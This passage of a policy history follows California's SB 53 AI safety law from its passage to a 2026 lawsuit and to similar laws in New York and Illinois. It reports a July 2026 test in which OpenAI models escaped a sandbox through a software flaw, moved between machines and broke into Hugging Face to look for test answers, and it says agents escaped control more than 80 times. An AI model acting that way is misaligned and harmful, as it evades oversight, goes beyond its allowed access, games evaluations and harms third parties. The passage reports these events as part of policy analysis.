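The complaint about penalties was better founded, because the amendments had raised the maximum fine for an innocent paperwork error. The associations also objected that a company might not know all the facts of an incident within 15 days. The law largely addresses this concern by letting developers amend a report when they learn more.

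Nathan Calvin of Encode said in reply to the bill's critics, "Some of these folks are just never going to be happy." The public list of positions partly supports him. In the committee's July analysis, the California Chamber and its allies were already at "oppose unless amended", and the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group were opposed. None of them had changed position after a dozen concessions. But the amendments had removed the grace period, so the sponsors could hardly expect them to satisfy a group that wanted time to correct mistakes.

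The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, had also opposed SB 1047, warning of harm to small startups. Its director of state government relations, Kouri Marshall, argued generally against state AI rules in Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025): "Lawmakers should be inviting innovation, not driving it away from the state." The group's members include Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the public fight against SB 1047.

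In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed a new political committee called Leading the Future, which reportedly had more than $100 million to spend against AI regulation. Meta set up two more committees that August and September, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project, each reportedly with tens of millions of dollars. Any legislator thinking about re-election could see that this money might be used against them, but both houses passed the bill by wide margins.

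### OpenAI's subpoenas to Encode

The bitterest dispute of the campaign grew out of a lawsuit unrelated to SB 53. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns its competitor xAI, had sued to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a for-profit. Encode filed an amicus brief, a submission from an outsider to the case, that supported some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind some of its critics.

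On a Tuesday evening in August 2025, a sheriff's deputy knocked on Calvin's door with a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI had subpoenaed both Encode and Calvin personally. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) put the date in early August. The San Francisco Standard reported on the subpoenas in September, but the demand for records about SB 53 drew wide attention only on 10 October, when Calvin described it on X, eleven days after Newsom signed the bill. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), Calvin said he had waited because he did not want the bill to become a story about Encode fighting OpenAI. Lehane's remark about having "worked to improve" SB 53 helped persuade him to speak.

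Kwon responded by posting all nine document requests, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced with hostile commentary in *OpenAI #15*. Several covered any part Musk had played in founding Encode, any money he had given it, and any coordination Encode had with him or with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, over OpenAI. Others were much broader, covering the name of every Encode funder, with amounts and dates, and all documents about OpenAI's own governance. The seventh request was for all documents and communications "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI".

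Calvin alleged that, while legislators were still debating the bill, OpenAI used the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate people who were trying to regulate it. He wrote that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. He accepted that OpenAI might have asked Encode about Musk in good faith, but he objected to the demand for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode refused to hand anything over, and according to Calvin, OpenAI never answered Encode's objection.

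Kwon called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation". He said that Encode had chosen to enter the case in support of Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind the group. He also said that OpenAI's lawyers had arranged the delivery by telephone and that the lawyers on both sides had been polite to each other. He described the word "all" in the request about SB 53 as standard drafting that lawyers expect to narrow in negotiation. He said OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only offered comments on aligning it with other standards.

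OpenAI had some grounds for curiosity, since Musk had publicly backed SB 1047. But its lawyers could have written a narrower request, as they did for an open letter criticising OpenAI, where they asked only for documents on Musk's involvement. For SB 53 they asked for all documents, with Musk's involvement as one example. Kwon's explanation also fits Encode better than some of the other targets. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas. Michael Page, a former OpenAI employee who had worked with several of them, wrote that at least three had filed no brief in the Musk case. These three had all criticised OpenAI's restructuring, and one reportedly received a demand for its documents about SB 1047.

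In August, a judge who had let OpenAI seek evidence about Musk's attempts to acquire the company said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope" of OpenAI's demands. The judge was referring to OpenAI's requests in general, not the subpoena to Encode in particular. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that such demands might suit a fight between large corporations but were "really oppressive" for nonprofits. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and said he might be risking his career by doing so.

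None of this proves that OpenAI's leaders set out to harass the bill's sponsors. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested they may have hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them closely, though he doubted this was any better. Whatever the motive, the subpoenas burdened Encode, which had three full-time employees at the time. Calvin said free legal help saved it thousands of dollars, perhaps tens of thousands. There is no sign that the subpoenas changed the bill.

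### Why Newsom signed

A few days before signing SB 53, Newsom hinted at a United Nations event with former President Bill Clinton that he would do so, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures*. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) gave two main reasons for signing: the experts he had commissioned had provided "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively", and there was no comprehensive federal framework. He asked the legislature to bring the law into line with any future federal standards that were at least as protective. He did not mention SB 1047 in the message.

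The governor's 2024 veto message raised three objections to SB 1047. Two no longer applied when he signed SB 53, because the new bill sets no safety standards of its own and his experts had supplied the empirical basis he wanted. SB 53 does no more than SB 1047 to address the third, his complaint about dangerous small models, so either that objection had never been decisive or something else now outweighed it.

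The experts' report made a second veto awkward, because Newsom would have had to reject a bill that followed advice he had asked for. But the sponsors still gave up the July audit provision, which matched the experts' advice on independent evaluation. This suggests that the governor's association with the report was not enough to protect everything it supported.

Newsom's office also got involved earlier than it had in 2024, when Wiener complained that he heard its objections too late. This time, the governor's staff helped shape the bill before he considered it in September, and Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation" in a statement quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

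The division within the industry probably helped, since Newsom could point to a leading Californian AI company that wanted the law, but it may not have been essential. Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047 who had recently left a post as a White House AI adviser, told Transformer that he was about 75% confident Newsom would sign by the end of September. The article was out by 5 September, before Anthropic endorsed the bill. Ball later called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices". He doubted that it would ease the public's main worries about AI, but thought it could still be worth doing.

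The lack of federal action explains less of Newsom's decision to sign than his signing message implies. Congress had passed no comparable law in 2024 either, and Newsom had already accepted in his veto message that California might have to act alone. But his view of Washington had changed. In 2024 he pointed to guidance that a federal AI safety institute was preparing, and by 2025 he was publicly criticising federal inaction. The Senate's vote against the moratorium kept a state law possible, but that alone did not give him a reason to sign one.

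Newsom's political interests are harder to read, and they gave him reasons both to regulate AI companies and to avoid upsetting them. Transformer noted that he might run for president in 2028, that polls showed Democratic voters distrusted AI companies to regulate themselves, and that his wife publicly supported AI regulation. But Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media said that Newsom "needs money from the tech industry". A weak transparency law let Newsom claim to have stood up to the industry while placing little burden on his donors. *California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted*, an article in Ars Technica, described the result in much the same way.

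SB 53's weaker text is probably the most important of these causes because it helps explain the others. Anthropic gave the switch from mandates to disclosure as a reason for its support, and Meta and Google had less to oppose. The report deserves some of the credit for the text, since it recommended disclosure and hardly discussed liability. The two bills differed in so many ways that Newsom's decisions on them cannot show how much each change mattered. He never had to decide on the July version, which included audits, and he might have signed it.

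## What the law has produced since January 2026

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. In November the state sued OpenAI over a much more serious incident, in which its models attacked another company. But the title page of the complaint cites older laws.

### The first accusation

In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets its risk thresholds and safeguards. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without the extra safeguards the framework requires at that level, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). These safeguards, which OpenAI had committed to and SB 53 had made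 binding, are supposed to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal Safety Advisory Group had found that the model lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

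Nathan Calvin of Encode read the same documents and wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". He thought OpenAI should have admitted the lapse or changed its plan before the release. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

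The timing is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. OpenAI explained what the rule meant in the same report that announced a model the rule might have held back, although SB 53 would have let the company amend the framework openly and give its reasons. But if a court agreed that the original wording was ambiguous, the Attorney General would struggle to prove a violation. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

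A company can also avoid a breach by promising less. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service that fetched software packages. According to OpenAI, they found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, because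 they reasoned that it might store the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing.

SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Nobody reported a death or injury, or damage anywhere near the $1 billion that would count as a catastrophe. That left only the law's fourth kind of critical safety incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The law excludes tests designed to provoke the deception. KQED reported that this exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to provoke hacking, not an escape, so the state could argue that the exclusion did not apply. It would still have to show that exploiting a software flaw counts as deceiving the developer, and that the episode revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

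The public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed a report anyway, because reports to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. When KQED published its article, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped containment. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have had no such incidents, or may have not disclosed them.

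Officials in other states had even less information. In a letter led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), fifteen state attorneys general told Altman that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They relied on news coverage, OpenAI's statement and a technical report by Hugging Face, which had counted more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. They asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop this type of test until it could run one safely.

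California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of AI agents that lasted about two and a half days, and further break-ins that came to light later, including some at foreign government health databases. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents were escaping, and that the company told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

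Bonta also accused OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He said it had answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. These are allegations, and *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) had no response from OpenAI when the suit became public.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. Some of its allegations would fit SB 53 well. Bonta claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies, and the act punishes both false statements about catastrophic risk and breaches of a published framework. One plausible reason for his choice is that SB 53 allows only fines, whereas the older laws let him ask a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models. Unfair competition law also covers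 business practices that break other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case.

The attack changed OpenAI's public position before the lawsuit. In August the company asked California to require developers to monitor their models for serious incidents, such as break-ins, during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. OpenAI said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that such costs could form a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he accepted that the protections might still be needed. California could avoid much of the burden on smaller companies by applying the proposed duties only to developers above SB 53's revenue threshold.

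Senator Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 a strong law but that the work was not finished. Calvin called the attack "scary" and was astonished that OpenAI could not promise to prevent another one.

### Who checks the companies

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted much of this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025). It pointed out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". The two big cases of 2026 began much as the group expected, the first when a watchdog read OpenAI's documents closely and the second when the victim noticed the attack.

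The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a more favourable assessment on 10 November 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather the evidence first. Its authors include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's expert group and has since joined Anthropic, and another who now works at the Office of Emergency Services. They know the law first-hand, and some of them have a stake in its reputation.

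Even so, they say SB 53 should not be the last word. They want California to do three things:

- build up the field of people and organisations able to evaluate AI models
- make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents
- prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research entirely and may speed it up enormously

They also argue that early administrative choices, such as how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports, will shape the results for years.

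Singer and colleagues write that the "trust but verify" approach empowers government bodies to check what companies claim, but that is a generous description of SB 53 as it stands. The state can investigate and sue, but Bonta complained that even subpoenas had gotten him little, and companies send their incident reports to a different office.

### New York and Illinois

Two other states have copied California's model. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Both require safety frameworks, incident reports and public disclosure, and Illinois uses California's $500 million revenue threshold for its main requirements. Encode, which formally sponsored only the California law, says it helped pass all three.

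New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. The difference would matter to officials trying to contain an attack that was still spreading, but the shorter deadline doesn't apply to incidents outside the legal definition.

Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to check whether they comply, which neither California nor New York does, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement too, but it was removed during months of negotiations under heavy industry influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Technology companies also lobbied fiercely against the Illinois bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not. The bill passed the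 House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously.

The framework and audit duties in Illinois begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits that California dropped from SB 53 would have started two years later. The Illinois law applies to the same kind of company, so the big Californian developers should still get outside auditors. An auditor would have had to judge whether OpenAI followed its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. But the audits test a company against its own commitments, so a company with a weak framework could still pass.

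Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Levi and colleagues see an emerging "patchwork", the same complaint OpenAI made about state rules in 2025. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a national framework emerging from state laws. The second view fits these laws better, because New York and Illinois borrowed so much of SB 53's structure that one set of documents may satisfy most of the requirements.

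The approach has won some support from people usually wary of regulation. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compared the three laws in October. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have introduced similar bills, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts among the signs of an emerging consensus.

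### Washington's attempts to stop state laws

The federal government has instead tried to limit state AI regulation. After the Senate removed the ten-year moratorium from the 2025 budget bill, President Trump turned to an executive order. The order, signed in December 2025, called for national AI standards and told the US attorney general to create an "AI Litigation Task Force" to challenge state AI laws, according to The Santa Clarita Valley Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026). Trump argued that excessive state regulation was stifling the industry, and Newsom accused him of "running a con".

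A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the task force would have to win in court, and only Congress could replace the state laws with a federal one. The order did not stop other states from acting. New York enacted its law the same month, and Illinois enacted the toughest of the three seven months later. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when Newsom's advisers proposed to build on it.

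By the autumn of 2026, the White House was offering self-regulation in place of state oversight. Executives of leading AI companies met Trump in Washington at the end of September and endorsed his approach (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had asked California for stricter rules. The two positions are consistent if a company prefers one national system but expects California to regulate in the meantime. Still, holding both makes OpenAI's support for state rules harder to rely on.

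Encode says it still runs the coalition it built against the moratorium. The coalition now has more to defend, including the audits Illinois added. Illinois could not have added them if Congress had made SB 53 a national standard in 2025 and barred states from going further, as some opponents of preemption feared it would.

### The dropped ideas return to California

At the end of August 2026, the California legislature passed two bills about outside checks on AI, and Newsom signed both in September. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that can assess AI models for safety. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

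The two laws help create the trustworthy auditors that the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have needed. A requirement that frontier developers use them was still only a proposal at the end of the year. Even the more modest step of helping to create auditors had critics. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, argued that laws of this sort go out of date almost immediately, at a time when people were already asking whether AI oversight was possible or affordable.

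On 18 September, amid alarm over the escaped models, Newsom signed an executive order to speed up both laws and seek recommendations for stronger ones. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The ideas under consideration included putting independent verifiers inside AI companies and requiring an emergency shutoff, or "kill switch", for frontier models. Newsom chose four advisers: Jason Goldman, a former White House official, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

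The recommendations were due on 16 November and came out two days late. As summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would reverse several of the choices that got SB 53 signed:

| Subject | SB 53 | The November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each company writes its own | The state sets a baseline for all AI companies |
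| Outside checks | Companies describe any they use | Mandatory testing and verification during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | No requirement | Companies must have verified shutdown protocols, and the state can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
| Incident reports | Four kinds of incident | A wider range |
| Recursive self-improvement | No limit | The state can cap its development and use |

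The proposals are in some ways stricter than SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models but would not have given any state agency emergency power to order a shutdown. The baseline would also apply to every AI company, which addresses Newsom's earlier objection that SB 1047 overlooked small models that could be dangerous.

None of this is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly and said AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Some supporters urged Newsom and the legislature to act at once, including Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, Encode's partner on SB 53. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, asked for a special session.

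Encode also seems to favor outside verification, judging by its record in 2026. It calls the Illinois law the strongest in the country and describes it mainly by its audits, the feature that SB 53 lost in 2025. In both disputes with OpenAI, Calvin complained that the company had been left to judge its own conduct or its own ability to prevent harm. Unless California acts sooner, the first compulsory audits of frontier developers will begin in Illinois in 2028.
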